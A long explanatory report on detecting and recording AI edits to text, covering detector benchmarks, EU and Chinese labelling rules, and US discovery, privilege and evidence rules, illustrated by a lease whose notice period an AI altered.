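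According to Nemecek and colleagues, the company also publicly cited concerns that people could get around the watermark, that even a low error rate would produce many false accusations at the company's scale, and that the burden would fall heavily on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI to help them write. Willison thought the commercial problem was decisive, because anyone determined to cheat could switch to an unmarked model.

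EU law has weakened, but not eliminated, the commercial argument against watermarking by pushing the largest companies to add watermarks at about the same time. When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. A tool advertised as removing the watermark received more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

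The technical objections have lasted better. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. OpenAI has kept its text detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives, while its tools for checking images and audio are open to everyone.

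## Estimating what an AI changed when no record survives

Suppose an AI changed "thirty" to "sixty" in a lease, which now reads "The tenant may end the lease by giving the landlord sixty days' written notice." If the lease has no log, signed history or detectable watermark, a detector can estimate whether an AI edited the sentence, and perhaps which of its words the AI chose. It can't recover "thirty", because that word is no longer in the text.

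### Three levels of detection and their labels

A detector can produce one result for a whole document, or one for each sentence or word. To train it, researchers usually take texts that people wrote before chatbots existed, have an AI edit them, and align the original and edited versions to label what changed. The detector then learns to predict those labels from the edited version alone. Its accuracy is therefore its agreement with the labels, which researchers make in different ways.

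Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HACo-Det*, had AI models paraphrase passages in 11,200 human texts. They credit a word in the new passage to the AI unless the old passage also contained it, but label every sentence in the new passage as AI. Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*, credit every word of a rewritten sentence to the AI. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, mark each word as kept, substituted or inserted. Ignoring punctuation, the AI's version of the lease sentence would get these labels:

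| Labelling rule | "the landlord" | "thirty" | "written" | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Human | AI | AI | AI |
| Bsharat and colleagues | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Bao and colleagues | Kept or inserted | Substituted or inserted | Inserted | No single label |

The last row is uncertain because MixDetect, like an ordinary comparison, can keep either "the landlord" or "days notice" as unchanged text, but not both. If it keeps "days notice", it pairs "thirty" with "sixty" and rates the change by how much the two words differ in context. That difference is very small for two numbers in the same clause, so halving the notice period would probably count as a minor edit. None of the three rules labels the deleted "to", which has no position in the new text.

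In the 2025 results, detection was harder for individual words than for sentences. The best detector Su and colleagues trained reached an F1 score of 0.831 for words and 0.966 for sentences. Methods that rely only on word predictability averaged 0.462 for words, barely above the 0.433 for random guessing.

### Scoring the extent of editing

When an AI paraphrases a paragraph, it may replace every word but keep every idea, so it is hard to attribute any particular word to the AI or the person. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by estimating how heavily an AI edited the text as a whole. Several of them work for Pangram Labs, which sells an AI-text detector.

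To train EditLens, researchers collected 303 editing instructions, had three AI models apply them to human texts, and measured the distance between each original and its edited version in two ways. One measure compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. The other counts how many phrases in the edited text have a close match in the original. EditLens learned to predict these distances from the edited text alone. Three experienced readers also judged which text in each of 100 pairs had more AI editing, and their judgments agreed moderately well with both measures.

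EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2 percent accuracy, compared with 74.7 percent for GPTZero, another commercial detector. AI-edited text was its weakest category, with an F1 score of 86.8 percent, compared with 94.1 percent for AI-generated text. Its average F1 score fell from 90.4 percent to 86.6 percent on emails and to 85.0 percent on text from a new AI model, neither of which was in its training data.

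The team also applied nine of Grammarly's standard edits to 197 human texts. "Fix any mistakes" got the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" got the highest. The scores sensibly rank the edits by how much the wording changed, but they don't measure how much the changes matter.

Thai and colleagues set a minimum distance below which an edited text counts as human, because they considered a comma or a corrected typo too slight to detect. If an AI changed only "sixty" to "thirty" in a forty-page lease, the edit would almost certainly fall below that minimum, so even a perfectly trained detector would classify the lease as human. The phrase-matching measure also ignores deletions. If an AI cut an entire clause, every remaining phrase would still match the original.

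### Finding the edited words

MixDetect, from September 2026, predicts for each word whether an AI edited it and how strongly. It multiplies the share of edited words by their average strength to score the whole text. A text scores 0.12 if an AI lightly changes 60 percent of the words (strength 0.2) or heavily rewrites 15 percent (strength 0.8), but the word-level predictions distinguish the two cases.

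Given one edited and one unedited word chosen at random, MixDetect scores the edited word higher 88.5 percent of the time. It is less precise within a single text, where its average precision is 0.68. This means that when words are ranked from most to least suspicious, about a third of those ranked at or above a typical edited word are ones the AI left alone. The predicted strength of a substitution correlates only weakly with its measured strength (0.38).

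MixDetect seems to distinguish AI editing from ordinary revision. In 86 sets of essays, the average score was 0.011 both before and after a person revised the essay, and 0.594 after an AI edited it. Human corrections to AI text change the score less consistently. Scores fell in 97 percent of cases in one collection, but in only 67 percent in another.

### Finding where an AI passage begins

Someone who pastes an AI's paragraph into their own report creates a boundary, and a detector can look for it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, borrow a method that statisticians use to find sudden shifts in a series of measurements. They score each sentence with an existing detector and test each possible boundary:

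**C = √(n₁n₂ ÷ (n₁ + n₂)) × |average score before − average score after|**

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sentences on either side. If the last four of ten sentences score 1 point higher than the first six, C is √2.4, or 1.55. If only the last sentence scores 1 point higher than the rest, C is √0.9, or 0.95, which is easier to mistake for noise. The software accepts a boundary if C exceeds a threshold, then repeats the search on each side of that boundary.

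Short sentences get erratic scores, so an improved version gives more weight to sentences with steadier scores. The software then sorts the segments into two groups and labels the higher-scoring group as AI. One false boundary in a human text is therefore enough to get part of it labelled as AI. The paper reports that its methods beat existing ones across a broad range of tests.

The method's guarantees hold only if the squared difference between typical human and AI scores, multiplied by the length of the shortest passage, exceeds a certain level of noise. If human revision halves that difference, the shortest passage has to be four times as long. The theory also assumes that each passage has a single author, so it suits a pasted paragraph much better than the lease sentence, where the AI's words alternate with the drafter's.

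### Where accuracy falls as the wording mixes

In June 2026, Bsharat and colleagues published a benchmark in which AI revises each text eight times. Each revision starts from the previous one and covers more of the sentences. The table gives F1 scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 at finding the AI-edited sentences.

| Revision | Instruction | Sentences edited so far | Student essays | Government reports |
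|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polish | 15% | 22.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | Paraphrase | 25% | 45.5 | 11.4 |
| 3 | Change the style | 40% | 65.5 | 17.1 |
| 4 | Compress | 50% | 52.7 | 13.4 |
| 5 | Expand | 60% | 69.7 | 34.2 |
| 6 | Change the style | 75% | 81.5 | 37.8 |
| 7 | Paraphrase | 90% | 77.5 | 42.3 |
| 8 | Polish | 100% | 78.0 | 43.0 |

F1 tends to rise as AI sentences become more common, even if the detector gets no better, which makes the drop at the fourth revision more striking. Accuracy on essays also fell, from 91 percent for the untouched originals to 63 percent at the fourth revision, then rose to 75 percent at the sixth.

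How hard an AI edit is to detect depends on the type of edit as well as how much of the text was edited. When Bsharat and colleagues held the share of edited sentences constant, compressed text was generally harder to detect than expanded text, probably because compression adds fewer new words. Tidying a lease sentence is closer to polishing or compressing than to expanding, so it is among the harder edits to detect.

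Some detectors flag untouched text almost as often as text an AI has revised. Fast-DetectGPT, an open detector, flagged 48.5 percent of news articles after the first revision, but it also flagged 47.7 percent of the originals. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a detector would notice a wrong number like "thirty", because the researchers told the AI to preserve names, numbers and facts.

*Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark with four classes of text: written by a human, polished sentence by sentence by an AI, reorganised by an AI, and written by an AI from a short opening. The best detector classified 97 to 98 percent of news articles correctly. For introductions to computer science papers, its accuracy was 93 percent when Claude Sonnet 4 had done the editing and 73 percent when GPT-4o had.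 Accuracy fell when another program paraphrased the text, but training on paraphrased examples recovered much of the loss.

The labels in this benchmark come from the instruction the AI received, so a lease that an AI was told to "polish" would count as low AI involvement even if the AI had halved the notice period. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues) also uses four classes, but models a text's creator and editor separately. This is useful because many policies treat human text polished by an AI differently from AI text that someone has disguised.

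Commercial detectors don't treat light edits consistently. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an AI lightly edited those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64 percent and GPTZero 38 percent. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80 and 49 percent. The detectors correctly identified AI involvement, but a school that took a flag to mean an AI wrote the abstract would have accused people who wrote their own.

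### Asking a frontier model who wrote it

General-purpose models are now about as good as specialised detectors at estimating what an AI changed. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single document, without web access or other tools, and asked what share of the ideas and what share of the prose came from an AI. The paper defines ideas as what the author decided to say, including claims, events and organisation. The table shows the range for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon on 36,427 documents.

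| Ideas from | Prose from | Documents | Prose judged correctly | Ideas judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 11,689 | 99.0–99.7% | 99.8–99.9% |
| AI | Person | 50 | 96–100% | 62–72% |
| AI | AI | 16,149 | 97.3–98.9% | 92.5–94.5% |
| Person | AI | 8,539 | 81.3–83.3% | 96.6–98.0% |

The last row, which covers AI-edited documents, shows the lowest accuracy for prose. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on a smaller sample, also got only 81 percent of the prose in this group right. The figures in the second row are rough because they come from only 50 short stories.

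These results apply only partly to lightly edited documents. The last row combines complete rewrites with very light edits, including texts in which an AI changed about 2 percent of the words, so the models' miss rate for light edits is probably higher than the average. Desai and colleagues also count any human text that has passed through an AI as AI prose, but count a model's answer as "AI" only if the model estimates the AI's share at 50 percent or more. A model that correctly estimated the share at 2 percent would therefore be marked wrong. The study doesn't test whether models can find the changed words.

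In a test on 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly attributed the prose of one to an AI, and Pangram 4.1 made no such errors. The researchers excluded non-English texts, so the results provide little evidence that such errors are also rare in other languages.

Unlike most detectors, these models can quote passages and give reasons, but the reasons need checking too. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. When it used this argument on texts that expressed human ideas in AI prose, its accuracy in judging who wrote the prose fell from 80 to 35 percent. It could easily make the same mistake with a 2019 lease that a firm had an AI revise. However, changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered very few verdicts, so the stated reason may not have determined the model's answer.

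The models can also often identify which company's model wrote a text, but not which version. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8 percent of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, so it is not reliable enough to fill in the "model and version" entry of a lost record.

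### Two calculations about false alarms

Suppose a firm checks 1,000 documents, of which an AI edited 100. A detector that catches 80 percent of the edited documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will produce 80 correct flags and 9 wrong ones, and it will miss 20 edited documents. The first row of the table shows this result, and each of the other two rows changes one assumption.

| AI-edited documents | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
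|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 1% | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 8 | 10 | 45% |

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled one "AI". But GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident results, and Pangram's rose a lot when they counted "mixed" labels. Anyone looking for AI edits would want to use the "mixed" label, so a low false-alarm rate for the "AI" label alone doesn't show that a detector is reliable for finding them.

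The choice of detector makes an even larger difference. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compares Pangram 4 with an open detector on 20,100 web pages from a control period. Pangram flagged 2 pages and the open detector flagged 1,593, nearly all of them probably by mistake. Pangram caught 71 percent of non-English AI text, and the open detector caught 36 percent.

Checking every sentence adds chances for error, just as searching for a watermark does. If each sentence of a human text has a 1 percent chance of a false flag, independent of the others, the chance of at least one flag in 50 sentences is:

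**1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39, or about 39 percent**

In a lease of 500 sentences, the chance of at least one false flag is over 99 percent, and the expected number is five. In practice, errors are probably not independent, because one person's style runs through the whole document. A human text is therefore more likely to have no flags than the formula suggests, but an unlucky writer may get several at once. For the same reason, five flagged sentences in the same document are not five separate pieces of evidence.

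### Leftover phrases, link tags and favourite words

People sometimes paste more of a chatbot's answer than they intended. A clause might begin "Certainly, here is a tidied version", or contain formatting symbols that a chat window would have shown as bold text. ChatGPT has also added a tag to some links to identify itself as the source of the visit, and the tag remains when someone copies the link into a document.

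A chatbot's introduction left in a document is strong evidence that someone pasted its answer, unless the document is quoting a chatbot. But it doesn't show how much of the clause the chatbot changed or what the drafter did afterwards. A ChatGPT tag in a link shows even less, because the drafter may have used ChatGPT to find a statute and written every word themselves, or copied the link from a colleague's email. These traces are also easy to plant and easy to delete, so finding none is no evidence that a person worked alone.

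Vocabulary is even weaker evidence. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" appears 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. Such ratios are useful for studying thousands of documents, but they are less useful for judging a single document because some people use "notably" often. As the title suggests, AI editing has no consistent effect on more general measures of style.

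Punctuation has similar problems. The models that Desai and colleagues tested associated spaced dashes with Claude and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks with Gemini. But word processors change quotation marks automatically, and a document assembled from several sources may well contain both kinds.

### When an estimate justifies an inquiry

An estimate can justify asking the writer questions if the passage is long, the detector's error rates were measured on similar text, and the questions would do the writer little harm. A publisher might reasonably ask an author about three flagged pages in a book whose contract bans AI drafting, but a single flagged sentence in a lease is a poor reason to question anyone.

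The inquiry should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the detector, such as emailed drafts, backups, chat histories and notes. A second detector adds less evidence than it seems to, because both may react to the same features of the writing. The person should also see the flagged passage and have a chance to explain it. Bao and colleagues warn against using MixDetect as the sole basis for high-stakes decisions about authorship or misconduct, and the same advice applies to the other detectors.

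An estimate can't replace a record, however accurate detectors become. Once a drafter has corrected an AI's "thirty" in a lease, the sentence is identical to one in which the AI never touched the number. A tenant's lawyer should ask for earlier copies of the lease. If one of them contains "thirty", an ordinary comparison will find the change, and the lawyer can then ask who made it.

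## Meeting the EU rules on marking and disclosing AI text

A lease may carry a mark from the company whose AI edited it, even if nobody kept a record of how the lease was drafted. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required many AI companies to mark what their systems produce. It also requires some publishers to tell readers when an AI wrote or altered a text.

### Two duties

Article 50(2) applies to providers, meaning companies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name. They must ensure that the system's text, images, audio and video are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

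Article 50(4) applies to deployers, meaning people and organisations that use an AI system professionally. If an AI generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on a matter of public interest, they must disclose this. Readers must be able to see the disclosure without special software.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), text that mixes human and AI writing can also need a mark. The disclosure duty applies to text published on matters of public interest, a broad category that includes politics, health, consumer safety and finance. "Published" means available to a fairly large, open-ended audience, so the duty doesn't cover a company's internal memo or a consultant's advice to a client, and it wouldn't cover a lease between two parties. The guidelines aren't binding, and only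 the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

Both duties can apply to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the AI's output. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, reports a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The exemptions

Providers don't have to mark output to the extent that their AI only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the user's text or its meaning. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt.

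The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. Its examples of exempt edits include correcting spelling and grammar, minor polishing of style, formatting and translation. Summaries need a mark, and so does rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. The exemption depends on the edit, not the product, so a chatbot that corrects one person's spelling and writes another's essay has to mark only the essay.

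A separate exemption lets publishers leave AI text undisclosed if it has been through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Reviewers must know the subject and examine the substance, which includes checking facts. A spelling check, a cursory approval or a review by another AI doesn't count. The exemption lapses if an AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off.

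The exemptions from marking and from disclosure don't match. The Commission lists an AI translation of an article as exempt from disclosure if a person has reviewed it, which suggests that an unreviewed translation needs a label. A news site might therefore have to disclose a translation that the AI company didn't have to mark.

### What the Code of Practice requires for text

Article 50 doesn't prescribe a marking method. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out measures that companies can adopt voluntarily to show that they comply. The final version came out on 10 June 2026.

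If the output format can carry metadata, signatories must record in the metadata that an AI generated or altered the content, then sign and time-stamp that information. This rule covers "containerised text", which presumably means text in files such as PDFs and Word documents. Signatories must also add a watermark, except to very short text.

Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, needs only the watermark, because the Code treats it as unable to carry metadata. C2PA uses invisible characters to embed metadata in such text, but Unicode experts objected to them. The watermark is mandatory above 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. This threshold is expected to fall as methods improve, according to PPC Land's account of the Code's glossary.

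Logging is optional and isn't enough on its own. A provider that logs must record only the AI's output, let users control what is kept and for how long, and delete the logs once they have served their purpose. Bontcheva and colleagues add that this measure doesn't create a general commitment to retain prompts. A log that followed these rules could contain the AI's sentence with "thirty" but not the instruction "Tidy this sentence".

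Signatories must also offer free detection tools, although companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if their tools are expensive to run. Signatories may restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do, because its results can be misleading.

Two of the detection rules would help in a dispute. On request, the detector must provide a signed result containing a hash of the submitted text, the time and the detector's identity, so the other side can check which text was tested. A company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one can read old marks, which matters for a lease that may last for years.

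### What the drafters dropped

The first draft of the Code, from December 2025, would have made publishers classify content as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted", but the second draft removed these categories. SCL's *European Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* attributes the change to a simpler and more flexible approach. Another likely reason is that Article 50(4) imposes the same duty whether an AI generated or altered a text, so the classification would have given publishers extra work without changing their legal obligations.

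The EU's optional icons keep a version of the distinction. Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes one icon for content with no human-created elements or editorial control apart from prompting, and another for human work that an AI partly modified. An AI draft that a person has thoroughly rewritten fits neither description well, but a third, basic icon shows only that AI was involved.

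Under the final Code, publishers that rely on human review must identify who holds editorial responsibility and document how their review process works, but they needn't record each review, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). PPC Land reports that media companies already bound by editorial standards can use their existing procedures.

This saves a lot of routine work, but it could leave a publisher unable to show that it qualified for the exemption. Suppose an editor approves an article at 16:00 and a colleague has an AI shorten it at 16:20. If the AI's change is substantive, the article needs a disclosure or another review. The written procedure can't show whether the approval or the edit came first, but a note of the approval time and a hash of the approved text could.

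### Who has signed and when the duties begin

The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the providers' section. Amazon, xAI and DeepSeek weren't on the list. The deployers included several Lithuanian and Greek news sites, Lufthansa and the European Court of Auditors.

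Signing gives companies a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't prove that they comply. Companies that use other methods must show that those methods are adequate, and national authorities will assess each case.

There are three main dates:

- **2 August 2026:** Article 50 took effect, including the disclosure duty for publishers.
- **2 December 2026:** The marking duty took effect for AI systems that were already on the market before August.
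- **2 February 2027:** Signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable, for example through a shared detector or a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use.

After the February deadline, investigators should not have to try one company's detector after another. Most established writing tools came under the marking duty only in December, so it is too early to judge how strictly authorities will enforce it against them.

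### Four edits under the rules

The table applies the Act, the guidelines and the Code to four edits. It assumes that the AI company has signed the Code.

| Edit | Must the AI company mark it? | Must the user disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI corrects the spelling in an article | No | Probably not |
| An AI tidies the lease sentence, changing "sixty" to "thirty" and adding "written" | Probably, with signed metadata if the file can carry it; no watermark, because the text is too short | No, because the lease isn't published |
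| An AI rewrites a paragraph of a news story about a town council | Yes, if the rewriting changes the meaning; with a watermark if the output exceeds 200 tokens | Yes, unless the story then goes through human review under someone's editorial responsibility |
| An AI adds 150 tokens of new text | Yes, with signed metadata if the file can carry it; the Code doesn't require a watermark | Only if the text informs the public on a matter of public interest and nobody has properly reviewed it |

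Spelling correction is the easiest case. The disclosure duty has no express exemption for standard editing, but a court would probably not call a corrected typo "manipulated" text. The Commission's rule about changes after sign-off supports this reading, since only a "substantive" AI intervention ends the exemption for signed-off text.

The lease is a harder case because moving "the landlord" and adding an apostrophe are standard editing, but "thirty" and "written" change the tenant's rights. To apply the exemption correctly, the software would have to detect that it had changed the meaning, and an AI that could detect this would probably not have written "thirty". It is safer for a provider to mark every edit, even those the law exempts.

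Whether the marking duty applies could also depend on how the editor makes its changes. The Commission excludes very short outputs, such as single words, from the duty. An editor that returns only "thirty" and "written" might therefore be exempt, while one that regenerates the whole sentence might not be, even though both would produce the same lease.

It is unclear whether the news paragraph would need a mark if an AI changed only its style, for example by making it much livelier without altering a fact. Under the Commission's general test, material changes that affect "meaning, style or intent" are not standard editing, so a change of style alone could require a mark. But the Commission's example of rewriting that needs a mark involves changes to style, structure and meaning.

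Lawyers also disagree about the 150-token insertion. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, reads the Code as requiring a watermark even on text under 200 tokens, though it can be less reliable. Freshfields reads the Code as requiring no watermark on text that short. The Code's wording supports Freshfields because it explicitly exempts very short text. But the Act has no such threshold, so a provider that hasn't signed the Code would have to argue that a reliable watermark wasn't technically feasible. That argument is fairly strong because short insertions are hard to detect.

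It is also unclear how to count the tokens. If an AI regenerates a 1,000-token document to add 150 tokens, its output is well above the threshold. If it adds ten separate passages of 150 tokens, it has written 1,500 tokens, but no single answer exceeds the threshold. This ambiguity may matter little in practice, because a company that builds a watermark into its model can apply it to answers of any length.

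### Could an auditor attribute a particular sentence?

Complying with all the mandatory parts of the Code wouldn't be enough for an auditor to tell whether an AI or a person wrote a particular sentence. The table compares what an auditor of the lease would want with what a signatory must provide, assuming the file can carry metadata.

| What the auditor needs | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Whether an AI generated or altered content in the file | Mandatory |
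| When the mark was made | Mandatory where the system knows the time |
| The AI system and the company behind it | Encouraged |
| The model's version | Optional |
| The type of edit | Encouraged |
| Which words the AI changed | Optional, as part of a detection result |
| The AI's exact output, including "thirty" | Optional, through logging |
| The drafter's original wording | Nothing |
| The instruction to the AI | Nothing |
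| Who approved the edit | Nothing |

A provider that took every optional step could supply good evidence. Its detector might show that the AI had changed two words in the notice clause, and its log might still contain the sentence with "thirty". But Bontcheva and colleagues recommend combining several operations into one metadata marker for simplicity, so the changed number, the added condition and the moved words could be recorded as a single entry, "text edited".

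These gaps are partly deliberate. The European Commission says that marking concerns how content came about, not who created it, and that companies shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. It also confirms that providers don't have to keep a full record of a text's origin and modifications.

WITNESS (2026), a human-rights organisation that works on video and technology, objected to the second draft leaving that chain optional. It proposed requiring information about tools, models, operations and their sequence, while protecting data that could identify people. This seems a reasonable compromise. The required information would have shown that an AI edited the lease before the last human change, but wouldn't necessarily have included the words themselves. California's SB 524 does more for attribution in its narrow field, because it requires police to keep the AI's first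 draft.

A firm can still use the provider's mark to check its own records. If a lease carries a signed mark from an AI company but the firm's log shows no AI edits, the log is incomplete.

### China's labelling rules

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, emphasize visible labels more than the EU rules do. Chatbots and AI writing services must generally add a notice to the text itself, whether or not it concerns a matter of public interest, and there is no general exemption for text that a human has reviewed. Files must also carry metadata that identifies the provider and gives the content a reference number. Online platforms check for this metadata and label posts as confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. Users can ask for text without the visible notice, but the provider must then keep a log of who received it for at least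 six months. An investigator could therefore learn more about who used the AI than under the EU rules, but not which words the AI had changed.

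## Using the record in court and in copyright claims

No general US law requires people to record what an AI changed in a lease, but if the lease ends up in court, either side may want whatever record exists.

Suppose the tenant emails notice to the landlord on 1 June, moves out on 1 July and stops paying. The landlord sues for July's rent because the lease requires sixty days' notice. The tenant claims that the landlord's office proposed thirty days and quietly changed the number before signing. A letting agent had seen "thirty" on the drafter's screen and mentioned it to the tenant. The landlord answers that an AI got the number wrong and the drafter corrected it 85 seconds later.

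A state court would normally hear this case, but most states model their rules on the federal ones, so the federal rules are a reasonable guide.

### Preserving the log and handing it over

The duty to preserve evidence begins when someone reasonably expects a lawsuit. For the landlord, that is probably when the tenant refuses to pay. From then on, the landlord has to suspend any routine deletion of the lease's drafts, version history and AI chats.

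Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) covers lost electronic records. If the landlord didn't take reasonable steps to keep the log and nothing can replace it, the judge may order measures to make up for the harm to the tenant's case. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the log was unfavourable, or decide the case against the landlord, only if the landlord meant to deprive the tenant of it.

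This duty often arises too late to help. If the drafter used Claude in December, Anthropic would normally have deleted its copy of the chat by the end of January. Nobody would have broken a rule, but the best outside check on the landlord's log would be gone. Courts can order AI companies to keep chats, as one ordered OpenAI to do in 2025 during copyright lawsuits, but that order lasted only a few months. A firm that wants the chat as evidence has to save it while drafting.

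Each side can then demand relevant material from the other, within reason, in a stage called discovery. The tenant should ask for the log itself and for the Word files in their original format. A PDF of the lease would leave out the version history and possibly the tracked changes.

### Are prompts and AI drafts privileged?

Two doctrines let people withhold documents. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. On 10 February 2026, two federal judges applied these doctrines to AI chats and reached opposite results.

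In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), the defendant was an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence and later shared them with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, and Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them.

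The claim of attorney-client privilege failed because Claude isn't a lawyer and the chats weren't confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to others, including government regulators. Heppner's lawyers also hadn't told him to use Claude, and giving them the results afterwards couldn't make the chats privileged. The work-product claim failed because the lawyers had neither prepared nor requested the documents, which didn't reflect their strategy at the time. Rakoff suggested that an AI used at a lawyer's direction might arguably count as the lawyer's agent.

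In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in Michigan, Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer for discrimination and was representing herself after parting with her lawyer. The company demanded everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, Warner replied that she had used ChatGPT as a "drafting tool" and that the material was work product.

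Judge Anthony Patti agreed with her. Paul Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product* quotes him calling AI programs "tools, not persons". He warned that if uploading information to an AI program ended the protection, little protection would remain in any "modern drafting environment". The company had also missed the deadline for its request, according to The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate*, so Patti could have refused it on that ground alone.

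The results differed mainly because Heppner had lawyers and Warner represented herself. Rakoff treated the work-product doctrine as a protection for lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's chats contained only his own thinking. Warner's prompts could reveal how she, as the advocate, was preparing the case.

Sharing a communication with an outsider usually ends attorney-client privilege, while work product normally loses its protection only if it reaches an opponent or is likely to. Anthropic's access to the chats therefore mattered much more to Heppner's privilege claim than OpenAI's access did to Warner's work-product claim.

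Above the Law's *The Heppner And Warner Rulings* (2026) asks whether the rulings conflict, and The Employer Handbook says they don't. The outcomes are compatible, but they don't settle whether the material is protected when someone who has a lawyer in a civil case consults a chatbot without the lawyer's direction. The federal civil rule protects material prepared "by or for another party", which seems to cover that person. But Rakoff explicitly disagreed with an earlier ruling that protected work a client did without a lawyer's direction.

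Later rulings have favoured people without lawyers. In *Morgan v. V2X*, decided in Colorado in March 2026, the court distinguished *Heppner* because someone without a lawyer is "simultaneously the party and the advocate", as EDRM's *Important A.I. Work Product and Protective Order Decision* (2026) reports. In June, a New York court refused to allow a subpoena to OpenAI for the ChatGPT prompts of a defendant who was representing himself, according to Mondaq's *Subpoena for AI Prompts of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied*.

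Parties to a lawsuit can disagree about whether one of them must name the AI tool it uses. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) explain that V2X wanted limits on using AI with its confidential documents and asked the court to make Morgan identify his tool. Morgan accepted the limits in principle but resisted naming the tool. A log that stores the tool's name separately from the prompts lets a party disclose one without the other.

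These rulings would do little to keep the lease's log from the tenant. The drafter made it before anyone expected a lawsuit, so it isn't work product, and "Tidy this sentence" isn't a request for legal advice. If the landlord pastes the log into a public chatbot after the tenant complains and asks how damaging it is, the tenant might get to read that conversation too, under Rakoff's reasoning.

### Getting the log admitted as evidence

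The landlord first has to authenticate the log by showing that it is what the landlord claims it is. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find the log genuine. The drafter could testify about it, or an engineer could describe the logging software and show that it produces accurate results.

Two other rules allow a written certificate from a qualified person in place of a live witness, as long as the other side gets notice and a chance to challenge it.

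| Rule | What the certificate covers | What it would establish for the lease |
|---|---|---|
| 902(13) | A record that an electronic system generated | The logging software works accurately and generated these entries |
| 902(14) | A copy of electronic data, usually checked by comparing hashes | The copy in court matches the log on the landlord's server |

A matching hash under Rule 902(14) doesn't show that the log was unaltered before it was copied. To show that, the landlord would need an earlier hash lodged outside the office. A certificate under Rule 902(13) is also open to challenge. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, quotes an official note saying that such a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable".

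The next obstacle is hearsay, an out-of-court statement by a person that someone offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. The answer can differ between entries in the same log:

| Entry | Is it hearsay? |
|---|---|
| The AI's "thirty" | No. No person asserted it, and the landlord offers it only to show what the AI generated |
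| A time that the software added automatically | Generally not, because no person made the statement |
| The drafter's note "AI got the number wrong" | Yes, if the landlord offers it to prove the AI's mistake; generally not if the tenant offers it against the landlord |

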